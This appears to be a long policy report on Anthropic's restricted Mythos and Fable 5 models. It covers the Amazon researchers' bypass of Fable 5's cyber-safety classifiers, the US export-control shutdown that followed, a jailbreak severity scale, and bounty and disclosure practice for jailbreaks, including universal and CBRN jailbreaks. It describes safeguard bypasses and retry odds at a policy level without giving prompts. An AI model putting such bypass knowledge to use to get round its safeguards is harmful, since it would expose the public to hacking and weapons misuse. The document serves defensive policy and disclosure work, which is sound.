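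A related suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model to everyone and presented the shortage as caution. The model was expensive, at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output once the credits ran out. At those prices, $100 million buys 800 billion tokens of output, so the company could evidently serve a few large customers. Outsiders cannot check whether it could have served millions of people in April. Even if there was a shortage, the danger could also have been real, and a limited release that suited Anthropic commercially could still have been the safer choice.

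The more substantial doubts concern how much the model added to what people could already do. Stenberg, curl's maintainer, accepted only one of the model's five findings and saw "no evidence" that it found problems in a more advanced way than earlier tools. Curl is a hard test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools, so there may have been little left to find. If so, the earlier tools had already found most of the problems, which supports Stenberg's point.

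Epoch AI also reports a claim from the startup AISLE that small models with downloadable weights can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. This shows less than it may seem to if the models were given code already singled out for them, since most of the work in finding flaws is knowing where to look.

Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws published was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but these records don't settle the matter. Epoch AI points out that Glasswing paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. It concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws may lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

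If public models could already find most of the flaws, withholding Mythos Preview did little to stop attackers from finding them. But it did deny attackers the model's help with the harder step of turning a flaw into a working attack, and Cheng and colleagues give that ability as a primary reason for the restriction. The sceptics' evidence therefore weakens Anthropic's broadest claims about the model more than it weakens the decision to restrict it.

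### How the restriction ended

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. The public got a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, which thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* judged the best publicly available model. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards on 2 June, but it was relying on them only a week later, and a reported jailbreak soon put their strength in dispute.

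Mythos Preview had been restricted for nine weeks since its announcement, less than the 90 days that a software maker then had to fix a single flaw. Some partners had started several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic still uses vetting. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models with fewer safeguards, and the Glasswing partners are moving to one of these levels.

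How long the head start over attackers lasts depends less on when Anthropic releases the model than on when someone else offers a similar one without effective safeguards. By June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched an early version of Mythos Preview but was well behind the version that partners used. If Epoch AI's trend held, ordinary progress would produce a model matching the partners' version around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the UK's hardest cyberattack test. Models that anyone can download are harder to compare with Mythos Preview, but in August one security blogger was already using Kimi K3 to try to rebuild an unpublished exploit.

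Open-source maintainers needed far longer than that. They produced at most 629 known patches in the seven months after the announcement, or about 90 a month. At that rate, the 4,458 reports without a known patch would take another four years. Unannounced fixes make the real pace faster, and AI tools that write patches could speed it up a great deal, but Anthropic was still adding new reports in November.

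## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and the US export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 because it trusted the model's safeguards to prevent people from using its hacking skills. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny access to all foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to ask Fable 5 to look for software flaws without being blocked by its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic and then the government, which reached opposite conclusions about how dangerous the finding was.

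### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released only to partners in Project Glasswing. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the company notified the government several times of the planned release, and the government did not object.

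*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing Fable 5 and promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged Jassy to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, and Jassy did so that day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

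There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. A letter from Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

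The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, including Americans.

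Talks in Washington had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier.

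The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds: a power to control emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

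### The government's concern

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says the letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would obtain the models. The reports are compatible if the letter identified the users officials feared but omitted the discovery that had made the fear urgent.

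According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, anonymous officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. An official also told Axios anonymously that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

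In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the order to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and said such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

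Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to do either, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained only a demand to pull the model. In both accounts, Anthropic left the models online until the letter came, but the accounts differ on whether officials had told it what to fix.

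Distrust had been building before the Amazon report. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post account that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied having links to China. This history may explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, since Mythos partners already had the model without most of Fable 5's safeguards and had little use for a way around them.

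### Anthropic's tests and their limits

When Anthropic tried to reproduce the results with other models, it found that many weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight of the other models Anthropic listed, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

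Anthropic concluded that the bypass had only entered what it calls the safety margin. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which makes it harder for dangerous ones to get through. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but allows it to find flaws that those models can also find. By this account, Amazon's researchers had obtained something that the safeguards block mainly as a precaution.

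These tests are good evidence about the flaws in the report, but weaker evidence of what else the same technique could have produced. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. If the bypass also worked on unfamiliar code, Fable 5 might have found subtler flaws that Haiku could not. A classifier presumably cannot tell in advance which kind of flaw a piece of code contains.

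Anthropic was therefore judging what the bypass had produced, while officials were judging what the model behind the safeguards could do. Using the technique on difficult, unpublished flaws that weaker models had already missed would be a direct way to settle the matter, but neither side has published such a test. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's testimony, as S&P Global reported it, included no such comparison.

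Anthropic also had a great deal at stake. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, it had yet to hold its planned share sale, and the order had shut down its best products. Its description of the evidence became less reassuring. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, mentioned a few minor, known flaws. The company's 30 June post added the exploit demonstration.

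There is little independent evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report and thought she was the only outside expert who had. She considered the behaviour ordinary defensive work. Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, though Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article in which she says the company was not paying her. Her view deserves more weight than the company's, but she saw the same limited set of examples.

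About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Mythos are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders lost in the shutdown than of how severe the bypass was. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still called the severity contested on 26 June. It also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. Anthropic had reported this in the model's documentation, so the government could have known before the Amazon report that the safeguards were imperfect.

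CAISI, a government body, could have been the neutral judge. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, the case for an emergency order looks weak, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

### The repair

Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, within days, some users complained about tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions.

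Even a small failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. At 0.1%, the rate implied by the 99.9% figure in CyberScoop, it is about 10%. Anthropic says the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and its monitoring might catch someone who tries 100 times.

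When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws when the company tested them. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the fix keeps almost nothing from an attacker. It is useful mainly if officials were right that the technique could have extracted more from Fable 5.

### Who learned what, and when

Amazon began by telling Anthropic, as coordinated disclosure recommends. But there was no agreed period for Amazon to wait for a fix, and within days the government had learned of the finding by telephone.

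| Date | Who learned of the bypass | From whom | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 11 June, exact date unclear | Anthropic | Amazon's researchers | The finding |
| 11 June | White House officials and Bessent | Jassy and Amazon | A spoken account, then the report |
| 11–12 June | Other senior officials | At least five other companies | Not public |
| Around 12 June | Moussouris | Anthropic | The report, in private |
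| 12 June | The public | Anthropic | A general description |
| Mid-June | The public | Moussouris | How the researchers had tested the models |
| 30 June | The public | Anthropic | The exploit demonstration and the comparison with other models |

Anthropic had Amazon's report but was not certain that it was the reason for the order. On the night of 12 June, the company said only that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis for the directive, and that the government had given it "verbal evidence". Officials may have had in mind other documents, from the five companies that had also called, which Anthropic was not addressing.

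An agreed reporting route could have prevented that confusion with little effort. If Amazon had sent the same written report to Anthropic and CAISI on 11 June, both could have reproduced the bypass, tried it on harder code and compared the results with those from other models, while Anthropic blocked the technique. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the order, well inside the 30 days it now plans to give other companies for serious flaws. Officials could still have demanded a shutdown if the tests had gone badly, and Anthropic would have known why.

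Such a route would also have specified the independent reviewer in advance. Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios that showing the report to Moussouris may have helped bring on the controls, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". A reviewer both sides had already accepted would have been harder to dismiss.

It might not have prevented the shutdown. The NSA reportedly wanted controls already, and officials could not have determined how much risk to accept from a model as capable as Mythos by testing one bypass. An 18-day embargo would also have been too long if attackers were using the technique. According to a Semafor report cited in the Executive Brief and based on unnamed sources, the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used it. Nobody has made the evidence public.

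CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process that receives jailbreak reports, reproduces them, tests them on other models and authorises publication. This would provide most of what was missing in June. It would also give the NSA early notice of ways to get hacking help from commercial models, which would create the same conflict of interest that critics see in its role in the equities process.

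### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, soon after Fable 5 returned. Assessors use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
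|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (uplift) | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools do as much | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | A single flaw | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost at once |
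| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically level 0, whatever its other qualities. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack is level 4, while help with an attack that common tutorials already teach is level 0.

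Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if the jailbreak has produced a serious new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that an Alibaba engineer found in late 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, an attacker would have gained a way into systems across the internet that nobody else knew about, so the jailbreak would score highly. If a present-day model produced the same output after the same kind of jailbreak, the attacker would gain nothing, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell, and the jailbreak would drop to level 0.

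This is consistent with the rule against lowering a score if that rule applies only within a single assessment. An assessor in 2021 could not have lowered the jailbreak's score on a hunch, but a new assessment today uses today's tools as its baseline. A low level also doesn't mean the world is safe. If several public models could find an unpatched flaw, a jailbreak that revealed it would add little and so score low, even though the flaw itself had become more dangerous.

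The scale would probably have changed the argument over the Amazon report without settling it, because the two sides disagreed about the first axis, capability gain. Anthropic found no gain in its tests, which would put the bypass at level 0. If the technique had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, as officials claimed, it would have scored far higher.

### Secrecy as a reason for a lower score

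The history of EternalBlue shows a weakness in the discoverability axis. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero on that axis, so its overall level can be lower than if the same jailbreak were posted online. If the secret leaks, the score rises suddenly, when the developer has the least time to respond. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to act, so it could work more slowly on a dangerous jailbreak because one researcher has promised to keep it secret.

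There is a reasonable case for the rule, since a secret technique is less of a threat this week than a public one, and a developer with 50 reports has to choose which to handle first. But the Amazon finding shows how soon a trusted reporter's secret can spread. Within days of Fable 5's release, the finding had reached the White House and the Treasury, and an outside reviewer had read the report. If five other companies found the workaround themselves, as Fox Business reports, Amazon's discretion did not make the technique hard to discover. Developers could avoid the problem by setting the deadline for a fix as though the jailbreak were already public, and using its secrecy only to decide what to publish until then.

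Developers also grade jailbreaks of their own models. The rule against lowering scores offers limited protection here, because the company that wants a low level also sets the minimum. If it judges that weaker models can do the same thing, the scoring stops at zero. After June, a developer has a strong motive to judge this way, since it might lose the product if the score is high.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software makers scoring their own flaws and favors having an independent standards group maintain the scale. Its author helped found a competing project at one such group. The piece also warns against relying too heavily on any single number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, became the basis for federal patching deadlines, but CISA has since replaced it for that purpose because CVSS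 doesn't account for whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed. A jailbreak score has similar gaps, since the same technique is much more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

CNAS suggests an axis called depth, which partly fills this gap. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. CNAS also proposes that the government make the assessment. A grade from CAISI would be more credible than one from Anthropic if CAISI published enough of its reasoning for others to check.

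### What Anthropic agreed to share

On 30 June Anthropic made a set of commitments to the government. It will provide:

- early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- the new safeguards it builds in response, for independent testing
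- its reports on attackers' activities, before it publishes them
- staff, computing power and expertise for joint security research
- evaluations and tools that the government can apply to other developers' models.

Anthropic will also take part in the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, which President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which lifted the controls, describes the agreement more broadly. According to DW, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report any malicious activity.

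Anthropic describes its commitments as part of a voluntary partnership, but Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company breaks them. Kessler told Congress that other developers now also know the department has such tools. OpenAI had already limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request.

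The published commitments don't define a "significant" jailbreak or set a deadline for Anthropic to report one. They also don't require the government to tell Anthropic what it has learned from others, or to give the company a minimum time to respond. A rival, customer or investor that finds the next jailbreak can still call the White House first, and Anthropic could again be given a deadline without the evidence behind it.

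## How outside researchers report jailbreaks

The Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards had a chief executive who could raise the matter with the White House. Most people who find jailbreaks have to use whatever form or email address the developer provides. If a technique works on several companies' models, they have to report it to each company separately, under different rules.

Suppose that in November 2026 a biologist finds a way of phrasing requests that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to answer questions about biological weapons. The biologist wants all four companies to fix the problem and would like to announce afterwards that it existed.

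### The routes at each developer

OpenAI would pay the biologist for the finding through its biology bounty, which it turned into a permanent private programme in July, doubling the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The biologist would first have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Under the rules for an earlier model, a winning jailbreak had to get answers to five test questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications" under the NDA.

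OpenAI's public programmes are of little use to the biologist. In March, it launched a bounty for safety problems but excluded jailbreaks and pointed researchers to its private programmes (OpenAI, 2026). Its bounty for conventional security flaws now pays up to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is more than three times the reward for a jailbreak that unlocks help with biological weapons.

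The table lists the main routes, based on the developers' own rules and the survey that Barton-Cooper and Gleave published in August 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Who can use it | What the researcher may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Nothing without OpenAI's consent |
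| Anthropic | Private CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Unpaid programme for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | May publish once the timing is agreed, and may tell other affected developers |
| Anthropic | Email address for other jailbreaks | Anyone | Unclear |
| Google | Buttons for rating an answer or reporting illegal content | Any user | No NDA, but no place to describe the method |
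| SpaceXAI | General safety email address | Anyone | No NDA |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | – | – |

The entry for Anthropic's email address is unclear because the company gives the address in the rules of a bounty that excludes jailbreaks. Under those rules, researchers may not reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic gives written permission, and Anthropic has no deadline for giving it. Researchers may report similar flaws to other companies. The rules don't specify whether any of this applies to a jailbreak sent by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak, which is slightly too strong for Anthropic because it does provide this address.

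In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply.

The same technique would fall under very different rules in Anthropic's two programmes. If the biologist's phrasing also got hacking help from Fable 5, the biologist could report that use without an NDA and eventually publish it. A report on the weapons answers through the private bounty would have to stay secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the hacking programme after the government had forced Fable 5 offline. Stricter rules on biology also have a safety justification, because a software maker can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, but no similar fix can protect the public from a pathogen.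 That justifies keeping the model's answers secret permanently, but it is a weaker reason for hiding the fact that a jailbreak existed.

Every company in the table grades the reports it receives, usually against criteria that outsiders can't see, though they can see Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks. Gleave has contacts at AI developers that the biologist lacks, because he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper write that developers dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for a fix and don't promise to act.

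Testing can also expose a researcher to legal risk, because asking a model for weapons advice breaks most developers' terms of use. Many companies promise not to sue people who test in good faith, but this "safe harbour" may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them.

### What 264 companies accept

The large developers' rules are fairly typical of the industry. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from lists by the market-research firm Gartner and searched company websites, bounty platforms and the web for each policy. They also compared 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws with archived versions. They sorted the companies into three profiles.

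| Profile | Companies | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Nine that encourage reports of AI flaws and explain what they want, 29 that add AI to an ordinary policy, and eight that send such reports to a separate address |
| Silent | 115 | Companies with a way to report flaws but no mention of AI in their own policy |
| Restrictive | 103 | 96 with no reporting channel that the researchers could find, and seven that refuse reports about AI |

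Google and Meta are among the nine companies that most actively encourage outside reports, but both exclude jailbreaks. Of the 11 companies whose policies mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. Ten policies mentioned model extraction, which means copying a model by querying it, and nine of those companies wanted reports of it. Jailbreaks mostly endanger other people, and Piao and colleagues suggest that companies treat extraction differently because it threatens their own intellectual property.

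The figure of three out of 11 comes from a small sample, and the study had no access to the terms of private bounties, through which OpenAI and Anthropic handle most of the jailbreaks they pay for. Its data end in August 2025, before OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's hacking programme. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor had done. But a researcher deciding whether to spend a week writing up a jailbreak would have no way of knowing that.

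### The criticism of non-disclosure agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the jailbreak bounties require secrecy with no end date, instead of the usual temporary embargo, which lets a finder warn other affected companies privately. Anthropic's terms apply this secrecy to "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)". Neither company's agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another developer, or a government, about a technique that works on several models.

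Joining OpenAI's bounty could therefore bar the biologist from warning Google. OpenAI could warn Google itself, since both companies are part of the Frontier Model Forum and its information-sharing agreement, but the biologist would not learn whether it had.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping a jailbreak secret even after a developer fixes it. If OpenAI blocks the technique in December and the biologist publishes it in January, attackers can try it on every other company's model. The argument is strongest when a jailbreak works on many companies' models, but that is also when a ban on telling other developers does the most harm. An agreement could forbid the researcher to publish the prompts but still let them warn every company whose model is affected.

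Strict terms may also drive away the people the bounties are meant to attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that comments on the technology forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty were largely critical, and that one person with relevant interests called an NDA "a lot to ask". A few online comments can't show how many skilled testers stayed away, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks professionally, so they have an interest in better terms. Developers can't easily measure the loss either, because people who refuse to sign don't appear in their records.

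Their proposal has two stages. Developers could begin the first immediately, by making four changes:

- NDAs would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
- Each developer would publish its grading criteria, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
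- Bounties would stay open all year and cover both weapons and hacking.
- Developers would regularly exchange jailbreaks and fixes, and publish how much they do so.

In the second stage, an independent clearinghouse would check researchers' identities, receive their reports and grade them against a common standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under a time-limited embargo. Afterwards it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund financed by the developers, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

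The first stage would give the biologist most of what was missing, and a developer can change its own contract without anyone else's agreement. The clearinghouse is harder to set up. Competitors would have to accept its grades, and it would depend on money from the companies it graded. It would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, making it an attractive target for thieves. Its main advantage over better contracts is that it would publish figures on how quickly developers fix what outsiders find, which governments and customers can't currently compare.

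### Why developers exclude jailbreaks

Google gives the fullest reasons for how it handles jailbreak reports. It prefers that people use the reporting buttons in its products rather than a disclosure programme, because it thinks fixes need long-term work. In policies that Piao and colleagues collected, Google also said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible.

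The point about sessions makes sense for most software bounties, which exist to stop one person from reading another's data or taking over another's account. A user who tricks a chatbot into being rude has harmed nobody else. But if a chatbot's answer helps someone make a weapon, the victims are outside the session. Google's buttons are also badly suited to reporting such a problem, because they collect complaints about single answers. The biologist could flag one dangerous answer but could not explain the phrasing that would produce more.

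Other companies told researchers that the behaviour was expected, that it caused no measurable harm or that it couldn't be reproduced reliably. Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that supports the developers: nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive messages. The comparison fails when a model supplies expertise that the user lacked, but it works for insults and for facts that a search engine would find in seconds, both of which OpenAI excludes from its safety bounty.

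Another practical reason is that an open bounty could overwhelm its staff with trivial complaints, since anyone with a chatbot account can look for jailbreaks and AI tools can write the reports. OpenAI's five test questions are one way to deal with this, because a submission either gets through all five or doesn't. A developer could set a similar test for anyone who wants to report a jailbreak, without making them sign an NDA first.

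Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers have a less creditable reason for not answering reports, which is to avoid liability. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could help plaintiffs prove that the developer was negligent, so a company may be safer if it never acknowledges a report. As evidence that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill to limit it, though the company later backed away from that position. This makes the motive plausible but doesn't show why any particular report went unanswered. SpaceXAI, for example, may have had too few people reading its safety inbox.

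Developers also have reason to want more reports. Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it, but its hacking programme for Fable 5 does not pay researchers.

### How far a jailbreak resembles a software flaw

The case for copying software's disclosure rules depends on how closely jailbreaks resemble software flaws. A software flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, and a developer who rewrites and tests those lines can often be confident that the flaw is gone. A jailbreak exploits what a model learned from an enormous amount of text, so there is no faulty line to rewrite. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either may stop most attempts and still miss some. OpenAI has argued that such problems don't suit bounties because they aren't "standalone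 vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

Models also give different answers to the same request, so a jailbreak may work once and fail the next time. Meta gives this as a reason for excluding some reports. Developers can manage this problem by setting a minimum success rate. OpenAI already does this in its safety bounty, where attacks that use hidden text to hijack a user's AI agent must work at least half the time to qualify.

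A more serious difference is that a fix may block one wording and leave the underlying trick usable. Research by one of the *AI Frontiers* essay's two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, made by combining simple techniques that were already public. Blocking one of a hundred would barely slow a determined attacker, and putting that one under an NDA would keep little from them, because they could build another from the same public techniques. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, which accepts jailbreaks for any company's model, counted 11 old ones that still worked on newer Claude models. 0DIN sells its expertise in jailbreaks, so it benefits from a high count, but old techniques that keep working are a good reason not to publish full prompts as soon as a developer reports a fix.

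If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, an outside report is more valuable than a patch for one jailbreak, because it can help train a filter that blocks similar ones. The results from the four models are consistent with this, since two of them resisted attacks much better than the others. However, safeguards that block more attacks may also refuse more harmless requests. Some repairs will still be slow, and the severity scale Anthropic drafted allows for jailbreaks that exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch".

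Software makers have long dealt with flaws that affect many companies at once. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares a set of flaws disclosed in October 2026 to the weakness that Dan Kaminsky discovered in 2008 in the system that translates web addresses. Many makers had to work together to fix that weakness. She expects more such cases as AI tools search the same widely shared code. The maintainers of a shared library can fix a flaw with one patch for everybody, but a jailbreak that works on four companies' models needs four fixes, because each company has trained its own model and filters. The companies can still share examples of the attack.

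AI developers run their most capable models on their own computers, so they can change a safeguard for every user at once, as when a new filter is added to ChatGPT. Software makers often have to wait for users to install a patch. Attackers were still using the Windows exploit EternalBlue to infect unpatched machines more than three months after Microsoft released the patch. An embargo on a jailbreak therefore needs to last only until the developer fixes it, with no extra weeks for users to update.

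This advantage disappears when a developer releases a model's weights, because a fix made during an embargo wouldn't protect the copies people already have. Keeping the jailbreak secret also matters less, since someone with the weights can remove the safeguards by further training and may not need a jailbreak. The biologist should worry more about hosted models, where the safeguards are still an obstacle.

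Some evaluators already treat the worst jailbreaks as security flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives developers advance notice of a problem if people widely agree that it is undesirable, it could soon give attackers meaningful help, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Universal jailbreaks qualify, but most other faults in a model's behaviour do not. Applied strictly, the condition about a fix would exclude a severe jailbreak that nobody knew how to block, although the developer would need the warning at least as much as for a fixable one, if only to restrict access to the model.

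Jailbreaks differ from software vulnerabilities in ways that affect how long an embargo should last and how much a researcher should eventually publish, but researchers still need somewhere to report them. A developer that can't fully remove a weakness can still use the report to watch for the technique, train a better filter or delay a release.

### One report for every developer

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic then began an invitation-only test for universal jailbreaks, and in a later round it offered up to $25,000 for ones related to CBRN weapons.

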